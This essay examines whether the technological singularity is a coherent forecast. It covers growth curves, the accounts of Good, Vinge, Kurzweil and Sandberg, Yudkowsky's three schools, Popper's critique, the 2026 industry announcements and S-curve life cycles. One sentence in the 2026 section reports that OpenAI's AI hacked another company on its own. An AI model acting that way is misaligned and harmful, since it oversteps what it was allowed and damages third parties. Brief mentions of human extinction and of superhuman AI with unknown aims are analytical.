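# Is the technological singularity a coherent forecast of a late stage of technology?

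## The forecast and the growth curves it relies on

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in technological progress. Writers define it in several ways, but the basic forecast is that technology passes through stages and that machines outperform humans in the last one. Some writers use the word for that whole stage, and others for the moment it begins.

A forecast of the singularity needs to cover how fast technology will advance as well as what machines will be able to do. The pace is usually estimated from a growth curve, a formula for how a quantity such as computing power changes over time. The most familiar curve in the history of technology is the S-curve, on which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Much of the dispute over the singularity is about which curve technology follows.

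### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" in this forecast goes back to *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial essay on the mathematician, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled one conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. He paraphrased it from memory in a single sentence, between a worry that people might lose interest in science and a remark about von Neumann's sense of humour, and did not mention machines that outthink people.

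The idea of ultraintelligent machines came from the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) describes a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He declined to guess how later ones would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them.

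Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" with intelligent machines. In an interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. His January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, which he calls "my first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that von Neumann had apparently been thinking of ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He listed computers as one way to reach it, along with large networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the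 human brain.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil supplied the forecast's stages and most of its growth curves. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, divides the history of the universe into physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of intelligence through the cosmos. His singularity is a future period of change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. It begins in the fifth epoch, so it is not quite the last stage. The plain forecast fits his view loosely. He expects technology to match and then vastly exceed the best human traits, but he describes people merging with machines, while the plain forecast has machines surpassing people.

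### Three claims under one name

Three separate claims appear together in this history: that machines will outperform humans, that progress will accelerate, and that growth will become unbounded. Ulam's sentence contains the second and hints at the third, while Vinge cares most about the first. Evidence for one claim can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

Machines could overtake people without any acceleration at all. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a review written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the simplest case. Hold human intelligence constant at some level H, and let machine intelligence rise by the same amount b every year from a low starting level a. The machines draw level after (H − a)/b years and then keep going, though no year brings more progress than the year before. It might still feel like a leap.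 People are poor at telling apart different degrees of less-than-human intelligence, so a steadily improving machine would look uniformly stupid for a long time and then pass through the narrow human range quickly. (This makes the feeling of a sudden leap rather weak evidence that anything has sped up.)

Machines also don't need unbounded growth to overtake people. *The Six Epochs* reports that Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, was scornful of computer chess in 1992. He lost to a computer five years later. Machine chess may well have a limit, but the computer only had to play better than Kasparov, and any limit is above his level.

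Technology could also accelerate without producing superhuman machines, and Vinge described how this might happen. Hardware would improve steeply for decades, but engineers would never automate the design work needed for further improvement, so the growth curves would level off. People would have very powerful computers, but none would ever "wake up". Vinge thought this would look like a golden age and would also be an end of progress.

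The third claim has a mild form and a strong one. In the mild form, nothing stops the growth, so it eventually passes any given level. In the strong form, the quantity becomes infinite at a particular date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. The word "singularity" suggests the strong form, but almost nobody defends it. Sandberg includes infinite progress among nine meanings of the term and adds that few people, if any, find it plausible. Kurzweil writes that growth rates will "still be finite", though extreme. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, explained that he had borrowed from mathematics the idea of a place where some regularity breaks down, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". The objection that nothing physical can be infinite therefore does not refute what the singularity's best-known proponents believe. The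 harder question is how growth that stays finite could produce a break in history.

### Four ways to grow

Let X be the level of whatever is growing, t the time in years, and dX/dt the speed at which X is rising.

Linear growth adds the same amount every year:

dX/dt = b, which gives X = a + bt

Here a is the starting level and b is the yearly gain. Someone who puts £100 in a drawer every month has savings that grow linearly. The gain stays the same, so it shrinks as a percentage of the total.

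Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year:

dX/dt = gX, which gives X = X₀e^(gt)

X₀ is the starting level and g the growth rate. X grows in proportion to its size, so it doubles every 0.69/g years, forever. Kurzweil often complains that people see exponential growth and extrapolate a straight line. His example is a group of biochemists who had spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted, in 1990, that anyone could finish within fifteen years. At a constant pace the job would take ten thousand years, but if the yearly output doubles each year, it takes about fourteen.

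Logistic growth, the standard S-curve, is exponential growth with a brake:

dX/dt = rX(1 − X/K)

K is the ceiling, which X approaches but does not pass, and r is the percentage rate at which X would grow without a ceiling. The bracket is the fraction of K that X has yet to reach. When X is a hundredth of K, the bracket is 0.99 and growth is very nearly exponential. When X is nine-tenths of K, the bracket is 0.1 and the percentage growth rate has fallen to a tenth of r. Sandberg suggests that knowledge might grow this way because, if the stock of useful facts is finite, the remaining ones get harder to find as it runs down.

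The yearly gain, rX(1 − X/K), is zero when X is 0 or K and largest at the inflection point, X = K/2. Each year's gain is larger than the last before that point and smaller after it. The percentage growth rate, however, falls from the start and is down to half of r by the inflection point. From there the quantity has less than one doubling left, even though the curve is at its steepest.

Hyperbolic growth is the one that reaches infinity:

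dX/dt = X²/C, which gives X = C/(T − t)

In hyperbolic growth, a quantity X at time t equals C/(T − t), where C is a constant and T is a fixed date. The percentage growth rate is X/C, so it rises in proportion to X. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit before T, when the formula divides by zero.

The made-up example below compares the four curves. Each quantity starts at 1 and initially grows by 1% a year. The logistic has a ceiling of 10, and the hyperbola has C and T both equal to 100.

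| Year | Linear | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 1.62 | 2 |
| 90 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 2.32 | 10 |
| 99 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 2.50 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 2.72 | 2.52 | no value |
| 200 | 3.00 | 7.39 | 5.06 | no value |
| 500 | 6.00 | 148 | 9.66 | no value |

After fifty years the exponential and the logistic differ by less than 2%, a gap that noise would hide in most real data. Suppose that human ability stays constant at 2 on this scale. The hyperbola reaches that level in year 50, the exponential in year 69, the logistic in year 73 and the straight line in year 100. Since all four curves cross it, we could infer almost nothing about which curve machines were on just from knowing that they had overtaken humans.

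### Where a curve could have a turning point

An exponential curve grows by the same percentage in every equal period, so any later stretch is the same curve at a larger scale, with no turning point of its own. Kurzweil often refers to the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. The writer Kevin Kelly objected on his blog, The Technium, that the moment when exponential growth seems about to shoot up to infinity will always be "just about now", because where the knee appears depends on the scale of the graph. On a graph of a thousand years of steady doubling, the bend seems to come near the end. If the graph stops a century earlier and the vertical axis is rescaled, the bend appears a century earlier too.

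Kurzweil, in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, accepted that the curve is smooth but argued that its consequences are not, using the internet as his example. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, had already pointed out that hardly anyone noticed when the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years in the 1980s, while the same fourfold rise from 20 million a decade later was conspicuous. This seems right, but it means that the turning point depends on something other than the number of nodes. The 80 million nodes mattered because of how many people they were reaching, which a graph of nodes alone does not show.

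Kurzweil's own parable of exponential growth has the same feature. Lily pads on a lake double every few days. They cover less than 1% of the water when the owner leaves on holiday, and seven doublings later they cover all of it. The story is dramatic because the lake is finite, which also means that the doubling stops once the lake is full.

An exponential curve also has a finite value at every date. So does the faster pattern that Kurzweil calls double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. He reports that computer speed per unit cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. If this pattern continues, the growth is super-exponential, meaning that its percentage rate keeps rising without limit.

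Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if its feedback is stronger than in exponential growth. Sandberg describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which more people means more inventors, inventions raise the output that feeds people, and population grows until everyone is back at subsistence. A larger population therefore grows at a higher percentage rate, so the growth equation contains population squared and its solution is C/(T − t), which becomes infinite at time T. More generally, if dX/dt is proportional to some power of X, a power of exactly 1 gives exponential growth and any power above 1 gives infinity in finite time. The date depends on the power. With the starting values in the table, it is 100 years away for a power of 2 and 1,000 years away for a power of 1.1.

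Sandberg notes that economists who model growth have usually avoided equations in which knowledge becomes infinite at a finite time T, because they consider this impossible. He thinks they reject such equations too quickly, since a model can describe growth well for a long time and then stop applying some time before T, as other factors take over. This is a fair defence of using hyperbolas, but it weakens the forecast, because T then marks roughly when the equation fails and we can't infer from it what the world is like afterwards.

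Kurzweil introduces the word "singularity" with the graph of y = 1/x, a hyperbola that goes to infinity as x approaches zero, but he rests his forecast on exponential trends, which stay finite at every date. Theodore Modis, a physicist who has worked on the same historical data, rejects both curves. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he argues that every natural process that looks exponential turns out to be an S-curve, which rules out runaway growth. Kurzweil replies, in effect, that when one method is exhausted another takes over. An S-curve has identifiable stages, but progress has nearly stopped by its late stage. A hyperbola gives a date for the singularity but no stage after it. A straight line or an exponential has no built-in boundary between stages, so a forecaster has to take one from elsewhere, such as the level of human ability. It is unclear which of these curves, if any,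 could justify forecasting a singularity as a phase of technology.

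## What the singularity is said to be, and which versions can be forecast

We can use a growth curve to date an event only after defining the event. Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, several of which appear together in Vinge's 1993 essay, and he mentions critics who would drop the term altogether. Some of the nine are ordinary subjects for a forecast, but others are so loose that no evidence could show whether the forecast had come true.

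### Nine meanings

Three of the meanings concern the pace of progress. The first, accelerating change, which Sandberg associates with Kurzweil, is exponential or faster growth in technology, accompanied by economic and social change. The second is the inflection point of a logistic curve, where growth stops accelerating and starts to slow. The third is infinite progress in a finite time, or a finite-time singularity, which hardly anyone defends.

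Two more versions of the singularity involve feedback. In self-improving technology, people use better tools to develop still better tools. The intelligence explosion is Good's narrower case, in which smarter systems make themselves smarter still. Engineers have had the broad kind of feedback for centuries, for example by using lathes to make better lathes, without any intelligence explosion.

The emergence of superintelligence is the arrival of something smarter than people, however it comes about and whatever it does next. An intelligence explosion would lead to superintelligence, but the reverse need not hold, because a machine could be smarter than its designers and still be unable to make the next improvement.

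Two meanings concern how the world is organised. The first is a phase transition, which proponents expect to produce a new form of organisation, and which they compare to the points in evolution when simpler organisms became parts of larger ones. Humanity might become part of a global superorganism or be replaced by artificial minds. The second is a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection increases both benefits and instability until a crisis ends the old pattern of growth.

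The last version is the prediction horizon, where change becomes so fast, or minds so superior, that people with present-day knowledge cannot foresee what follows. Strictly speaking, this is about what forecasters can foresee. Two people could watch the same machines appear and disagree about whether there was a horizon because one was better at forecasting.

Sandberg complains that writers often conflate things that would probably, but not necessarily, happen at the same time. Even a single meaning can leave the scope and speed of the change unclear. The change might be local, with one group or machine pulling ahead, or global, with the whole economy speeding up. It might take place on the timescale of computers or on that of history. Writers also disagree about whether the important thing is an event, a process or a long trend, which matters if the singularity is supposed to be a late stage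 of technology. The arrival of superintelligence would be an event, while accelerating change is a continuing trend. Of the main meanings, only the phase transition includes a new stage by definition.

### Three schools and their quarrel

In a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, reduced the list to three schools: accelerating change, the "event horizon" (another name for the prediction horizon) and the intelligence explosion. He gave each school a fairly modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

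The core claim of accelerating change is that people underestimate future change because they expect about as much as they have seen in their own lifetimes, while technology feeds on itself and so changes faster over time. The strong claim is that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

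The core claim of the event horizon version is that humans have been the smartest minds on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and that a future with smarter minds will differ in kind from the past. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov. To know where it would move, you would have to play at its level.

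The idea of an intelligence explosion starts from the premise that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that raises intelligence can lead to more such technology. The strong claim is that this process works like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement triggers 0.9 others, a single improvement leads to a total of ten, counting itself (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), and the chain dies out. If each triggers 1.1, the fiftieth round contains about 117 improvements, and the chain keeps growing until something outside it intervenes.

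Yudkowsky argues that the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecast for the year 2099 might extend Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Such a forecast predicts what superhuman minds will do, which the strong event horizon rules out. It also assumes that those minds would improve chips at the same pace as human engineers, contrary to the strong intelligence explosion. The strong event horizon and the strong intelligence explosion also conflict with each other, because if nobody can predict anything about a world with superhuman minds, nobody can predict that those minds will keep improving themselves.

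Yudkowsky counts himself in the intelligence-explosion school, so he is not neutral, but the conflict with Kurzweil's view looks real. Kurzweil has a partial answer. In his account, as Sandberg summarises it, each stage of technology already helps to create the next, so the curve already includes the feedback. The curve might continue smoothly past human level if AI systems that do research are just the newest tool. But if they speed up research in a way that no earlier tool did, the old curve stops being a guide at about that point. Past data can't easily settle this, because no earlier tool could take over the whole of research.

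### Four tests

A coherent forecast of any of these things should meet four conditions:

- Observers could agree that the event had happened.
- The forecast is consistent with the model it rests on.
- Evidence available beforehand bears on the date or the probability.
- Some outcome would count against it.

A forecast can meet all four and still be wrong, as weather forecasts often are. The table applies them to the main meanings.

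| Meaning | Could observers agree? | Consistent with its model? | Evidence beforehand? | What would count against it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating change | Yes, for a named quantity | Yes for a trend, no for a turning point on an exponential | Past growth rates | A lasting fall in the growth rate |
| Intelligence explosion | Only with an agreed size and speed | Yes, if improvements trigger enough further ones | The effect of AI on AI research so far | Machines do nearly all AI research and progress doesn't speed up |
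| Emergence of superintelligence | Only with an agreed set of tasks | Yes, on any curve that passes human level | Trends in hardware and in performance on tasks | People stay ahead past a stated date |
| Prediction horizon | Only with agreed questions and a time range | Yes for its arrival, no for confident claims about what follows | Weak: how far ahead forecasters can see | Forecasts keep coming true after superhuman machines arrive |
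| Phase transition | No, until someone describes the new organisation | Hard to say without a detailed model | Mostly analogies with evolution | Very little |

Accelerating change is the version that works best as a forecast, because anyone can check whether the computing power that a dollar buys is growing faster than it used to. But this is only a trend, so the forecaster still has to choose a threshold that counts as the singularity and defend that choice.

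The emergence of superintelligence has the opposite problem. It is an event, but "smarter than people" is not a single measurement, and a machine can be far ahead at one task and behind at another. Once people agree on a set of tasks, the forecast becomes fairly ordinary, and Vinge shows how evidence can bear on its date. At a workshop he describes from August 1992, most participants thought that computer hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case existing hardware might be ten billion times too weak and the singularity might never come. A discovery about neurons could therefore have moved the forecast by decades or overturned it. Vinge said that he would be surprised if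 superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is close to the majority's range. He also expected many false starts in developing the software, and he could not estimate their number from the hardware.

The forecast of an intelligence explosion would be wrong if machines took over nearly all AI research and progress did not speed up. Few of the other meanings of "singularity" give forecasts that could be shown wrong so clearly.

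The phase transition is the weakest of the five. Sandberg calls this kind of model largely qualitative, and says the transition is undefined without a detailed model of the parts that are supposed to merge. If two observers disagreed about whether a world in which most people consult AI systems every day is already a superorganism, I don't see how they could settle it.

### Can anyone forecast a horizon?

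Vinge described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded", but he also gave a range of dates for it. This looks like a paradox, because predicting the singularity seems to require the same models that are supposed to fail when it arrives.

Predicting when the singularity will arrive doesn't require predicting what follows, so the models used only have to hold until then. Vinge's dates concern only the arrival. He based them largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, a trend that could hold right up to the first superhuman machine even if it meant nothing afterwards.

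How much can people say about the other side? The strong event horizon is that they can say nothing, and here the chess example works against it. A weak player can't predict Deep Blue's next move, but can predict very confidently that Deep Blue will win. The better the machine plays, the safer that prediction becomes. Superior intelligence hides the means while making some of the results easier to foresee, provided we know what the machine is trying to do. (With a superhuman AI we might not know that, which is a more serious obstacle than its intelligence.)

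Vinge himself departed from the strong version. He wrote that minds after the singularity would communicate at very high bandwidth, discussed what would happen when pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and listed human extinction among the possible outcomes. He admitted that for the days and months after the event he had "only analogies", chiefly the rise of humankind. His approach is reasonable if the singularity hides the details of the future but leaves some broad features predictable, but if we had to discard every model, we would have to discard his analogies too.

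Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human-like mind running very fast. It would make discoveries sooner, but they would be the sort that people make, so it doesn't give him much of a horizon. A "strongly superhuman" mind would be better in some way that speed can't supply. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind run at high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of doggy living. He thought the best guesses about life after the singularity would come from considering the strong kind, but that it was hard to say precisely what such a mind would be like. The horizon therefore depends on the least definite part of his account.

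A measurable version is still possible. Vinge reported that science-fiction writers, who had once placed unknowable futures millions of years ahead, now placed them "soon". That suggests measuring the horizon by how far ahead people can forecast before they do no better than chance. Researchers could collect forecasts on a fixed set of questions, such as population, energy use and which diseases have cures, and see whether that distance shrinks from decades to months. They would have to choose the questions carefully, because some things, such as sunrise times, would stay predictable through any singularity.

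It is harder to say whose horizon is meant. Hardly anyone in 1993 could have described 2026 in much detail, yet people got there one day at a time and never came to a point they couldn't see past. People may already have passed the horizon without noticing if it is set by what could be foreseen in 1993, but nobody can ever reach it if it moves with the observer. A forecaster has to say which is meant, and how short the range of foresight must become before observers could agree that the horizon had arrived.

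### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper had a more general objection to forecasts of this kind. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism* was "historicism", by which he meant the attempt to predict human development by finding the laws, rhythms or trends that underlie history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the summary in Popper's preface, which has five steps:

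1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. We therefore cannot predict the future course of history.
4. A theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics is therefore impossible.
5. Historicism, which aims at such a theory, therefore collapses.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper's short defence of this step is that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He admitted that this was not a logical proof but said he had a longer argument that was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the longer argument concludes that no scientific predictor, "human or otherwise", can predict its own future results. McDonough's example of a failed forecast is Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the trends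 in population and resources but could not have known what people would later learn about growing food.

This argument is hard to resist when applied to the contents of discoveries. Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, points out that anyone who could predict a discovery in full detail could make it immediately. Forecasters often lack even the necessary concepts. Aristotle, for example, could not have understood modern genetics without learning our science from the ground up. Rescher also quotes Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate in physics, who thought it highly improbable that there was any appreciable amount of subatomic energy to tap.

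But predicting how fast knowledge will grow is different from predicting what it will contain. The people who expected in 1990 that the human genome would be sequenced within fifteen years didn't need to know the sequence. Rescher sees no inherent problem in predicting that a certain discovery will be made, and is confident that future scientists will predict and control nature better than we do. The phrase "growth of knowledge" in step 2 covers both contents and rate, but Popper's short defence supports only the claim about contents. Someone who forecasts that machines will outperform people, or that progress will speed up, makes no claim about what the machines will discover.

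The rate sometimes depends on the contents, so the two can't be fully separated. Sequencing the genome was largely a matter of doing a known job faster. If superhuman AI needs only more of what engineers already know how to do, forecasting its date is the same kind of problem. But if it needs an idea that nobody has had yet, Popper's argument applies to the date too, since we can't predict when someone will have an idea without knowing roughly what it is.

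Popper had another, less famous argument that seems to me more damaging to singularity forecasts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he held that long-range prophecies work only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. The solar system is one, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, but modern society plainly isn't, so historicists were wrong to hope for similar predictions about it. Outside such systems, forecasters have only trends, which can stop or reverse when the conditions that produced them change. Popper even gave technical progress as an example of a trend that people mistake for a law. This is awkward for the strong claim of accelerating change, which relies on a smooth curve from the past to predict when particular technologies will arrive.

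Popper did allow conditional predictions, of the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". McDonough notes that he accepted some economic predictions of this kind, and that his real targets were grand claims about epochs, such as Marx's sequence of feudalism, capitalism and socialism. Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion is also conditional: if a machine can outdo people at designing machines, then a rapid rise in machine intelligence will follow. People can debate whether the rise would follow and look for evidence on whether the condition holds. A fixed series of stages with the singularity near its end, like Kurzweil's epochs, is much closer to what Popper attacked.

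Phrasing a claim as a conditional isn't enough to make it a testable forecast. Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understood the threat and feared it. If it never happens, a defender can always say that it must have been impossible. Only the dates Vinge attached make it possible to prove his forecast wrong.

Rescher describes a trade-off between how informative an estimate is and how confident we can be in it. We might estimate that a tree is 25 feet high, be quite sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet, and be completely sure that it is between an inch and a hundred yards. A prediction that AI will some day transform everything is about as secure as the last of these estimates, and about as uninformative.

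### The announcements of 2026

In 2026 several of the best-known people in the technology industry said that the singularity had already started. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, claimed in July that it had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Days earlier, his company's AI had hacked another company on its own. Elon Musk said much the same that month. In August Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, announced that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and placed humanity in its "foothills". In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that it had begun. In his newsletter *Import AI 477* (2026), he calls it "evident" that we are in the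 early stages.

It is hard to say what would show Altman's forecast to be wrong, because it is hard to say what he is claiming. In January 2025 he wrote that we were near the singularity but that it was "unclear which side". That June he argued that AI had passed the event horizon. In July 2026 he said that "we are now in the singularity" and that "this is the moment", while also describing progress as one exponential with no single tipping point. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in December he told a podcast that we were "on the eve of the singularity". If observers could recognise the event, it would not be under way in July and still to come in December. Sanders notes that no agreed threshold exists. Without one, nobody can tell which side we are on, so Altman's first remark may be the most defensible of the four.

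The Collisons' date is precise to the day, but that precision doesn't help us check it. We would need some quantity that crossed a threshold between 31 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Hassabis's metaphor of foothills implies that much greater progress lies ahead, but it doesn't specify how much or how long it will take. If progress stalled in 2027, he could still say that the greater progress was yet to come.

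Clark's claim is closer to being checkable. He thinks the singularity has begun because AI is starting to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously, and outsiders can investigate that. But many people could accept the evidence and still not call it the singularity, because a technology can do original science without causing an intelligence explosion or making the future unpredictable.

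Anthropic's economists also provided figures to accompany the lecture, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. They put US output in 2030 at about $33.5 trillion, in 2025 prices, if AI gives the economy no extra boost. Their three AI scenarios raise that figure by 1.6%, 8.3% and 32.4%. In the most extreme, output reaches about $44.4 trillion and the economy is growing by 15.4% a year by around 2030. 凤凰网 equates this scenario with the singularity, which would make the singularity easy to recognise, since statisticians will measure output in 2030 anyway. An output of $36 trillion would rule out the extreme scenario, but it would not refute Clark, because an economy can be in the "early stages" at any level of output.

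In his December interview, Altman said it was hard to have a strong intuition about what models much smarter than people could do, or how quickly. He wanted governments to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, so that people can still "make good predictions about the future". He evidently thinks people could choose to keep the future predictable. If they did, the prediction horizon might never come, even with superhuman machines.

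### Milestones with definitions

Some forecasters have dropped the word "singularity" and defined narrower events. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses two. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists roughly when an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

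These do much better on the four tests. The forecasters attach dates and probabilities to both milestones, and they revised them in November 2026 after new estimates of how fast AI research was moving, so evidence can change the forecasts. The forecasts will be clearly wrong if the dates pass and companies still depend on their human researchers.

The definitions are still vague in borderline cases. No company will face the choice between its machines and the world's best researchers, so observers will have to judge what it would prefer, and most of the evidence will be inside the company. "Virtually all tasks" leaves room to argue over the exceptions. Lifland and colleagues also describe the top-expert-dominating AI as able to automate all white-collar work, but an AI might beat every expert at nearly every task and still cost too much to replace them. Even so, people on both sides of these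 disputes would know roughly what they were looking for.

Both milestones leave out part of Vinge's idea because they are only about AI. Vinge allowed for other routes to the singularity, and thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building a superhuman one from scratch. If a group of augmented people transformed the world, that would be a singularity in Vinge's sense, even if no superhuman AI researcher had ever existed.

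More importantly, both definitions leave out the break in history. They are versions of the claim that machines will outperform humans, and neither includes a claim that progress will then accelerate, let alone that growth will become unbounded. A company might have superhuman AI researchers that spend most of their time waiting for computers to finish experiments. Yudkowsky complained that people who define the singularity as the inflection point of technological growth have a definition but no thesis, because nothing follows from it. The same would be true of these milestones if forecasters stopped at defining them. To forecast an intelligence explosion, they also need a claim about how much faster research would go once a superhuman AI researcher was doing it.

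## What a late or final stage means on an S-curve

People who place the singularity at a late stage of technology need to say what the stages are. The usual account is the technology life cycle, which follows an S-curve from a slow start to maturity. A "late stage" could be the flat part at the top of that curve, but people also use the phrase for the period of fastest change or for the last kind of technology on a list, and the forecast is very different in each case.

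### The technology life cycle

When a technology is new, engineers spend much of their effort on experiments that fail, so they make little improvement. Once they know what works, the same effort produces much more. Eventually the easy improvements run out. Richard Foster, a management consultant who popularised the S-curve in the 1980s, plotted it against effort rather than time. On his version, a technology can also stop improving because nobody is paying for the work.

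Researchers disagree about why technologies mature, and *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) collects several explanations. Foster suggested that maturing may be innate to each technology. Others have pointed to limits of size and complexity, or to a shortage of new ways to combine existing parts. A technology can also mature when firms abandon it, and in that case its maturity need not be permanent.

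Performance doesn't always follow a smooth S-curve. Sood and colleagues compared several ways of predicting the performance of 25 technologies in six markets. A model in which performance jumps, stays flat for a while and then jumps again did better than the usual smooth curves, including the logistic. Technologies with long average gaps between jumps continued to make large ones. A flat stretch is therefore weak evidence that a technology has reached its late stage.

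The classic measurements of the life cycle concern adoption rather than performance. In 1971 John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric compared pairs of products that meet the same need, such as soap and synthetic detergent, and tracked the newer product's share of the market, f. Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, sets out their model, in which the ratio of the new product's share to the old one's grows exponentially:

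f/(1 − f) = e^(c(t − h))

Here h is the year in which the new product has half the market, and c sets the speed. The ratio is 1/9 when the new product has 10% of the market and 9 when it has 90%, so the ratio grows 81-fold in between. This takes about 4.4/c years, which Fisher and Pry called the "takeover time".

Fisher and Pry fitted the model to 17 substitutions. Synthetic rubber had a takeover time of 58 years, and organic insecticides one of 19. After rescaling for these different speeds, all 17 cases fell close to a single curve. The main outliers were for rubber, because of the large effort to promote synthetic rubber during the Second World War. Some of the curves were partly forecasts, and these are less impressive. The forecast midpoint for plastics replacing metal in cars was 1981, a decade after the paper, but cars are still mostly metal, at least by weight.

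A market share can't exceed 100%, so a product that completely replaces another has to level off. This doesn't show that the product has stopped improving or that it will keep its position. In steelmaking, for example, open-hearth furnaces replaced the Bessemer process, going from 10% to 90% of the steel that the two methods made between them from about 1886 to 1928. For some 35 years after that, the open hearth looked like a mature technology that had beaten its rival. Basic oxygen furnaces then replaced it, going from 10% to 90% between about 1963 and 1973.

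*Time for a Change* (Grubler, 1997) gives an example measured in miles of canal rather than as a share. The United States canal network followed a logistic curve with an estimated ceiling of 4,000 miles and a midpoint in 1835, and took 31 years to grow from 10% to 90% of that ceiling. The actual network peaked at 4,053 miles in 1851, then shrank rapidly because railways took its traffic. A logistic curve never declines, so a forecast based on it in 1851 would have kept the network at about 4,000 miles indefinitely.

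### The flat part at the top

If the late stage is the last part of a single S-curve, progress slows during it rather than accelerating. On the curve fitted to the canals, the network grew by about 140 miles a year in 1835 and by less than 50 in 1851.

The slowdown contradicts an accelerating singularity only if "late" and "accelerating" apply to the same quantity. Cars replaced horses on American roads with a takeover time of twelve years, and according to Grubler the process was complete by the 1930s, which put the car at the end of its substitution curve. But the number of cars kept growing because people found new uses for them, such as commuting from suburbs, and by the 1990s there were about 150 million.

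Machines could be doing 95% of all research, which is late on a substitution curve, while their abilities were still rising faster every year. Progress can therefore be accelerating late in the replacement of people, but not late on an S-curve of machine ability.

### The midpoint

Some writers define the singularity as the midpoint of an S-curve, where growth is fastest. Half of the total growth is still to come at that point, so a singularity in this sense is not a late stage.

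This definition can also give the singularity an odd date. Sandberg describes work by D. J. LePoire, who estimated how complete each branch of physics was at different dates, got roughly logistic curves, and fitted a logistic curve to physics as a whole, with a midpoint of 1925. On this definition, physics had its singularity around the time that physicists were working out quantum mechanics, when no machine could outthink them.

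Sandberg also suggests that if the number of useful facts to discover is limited, the rise from knowing very few of them to knowing nearly all may be very brief by historical standards. A logistic curve with a rate of 0.5 a year goes from 1% to 99% of its ceiling in about 18 years. On a graph covering ten thousand years, that rise would look like a vertical step, and the midpoint and the start of the final plateau would seem to coincide.

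This is probably the best argument for calling the singularity the start of a last stage on an S-curve. In that stage, though, people and machines would already know nearly everything, so they would discover almost nothing. The world would be very advanced but static, unlike the future of ever-faster change that Kurzweil describes.

### The last kind of technology

A stage can also be a kind of technology, with no particular position on any curve. The Czech philosopher Radovan Richta thought of stages this way. He is best known for *Civilization at the Crossroads* (1966), a report by a large research team he led. *Radovan Richta’s legacy is also inspiring for economists* (Džbánková, 2025) summarises his theory of technical evolution as a sequence of tool, machine and automation. A person using a tool supplies both the effort and the control. A machine supplies the effort, but a person still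 controls it. An automated system takes over the control as well.

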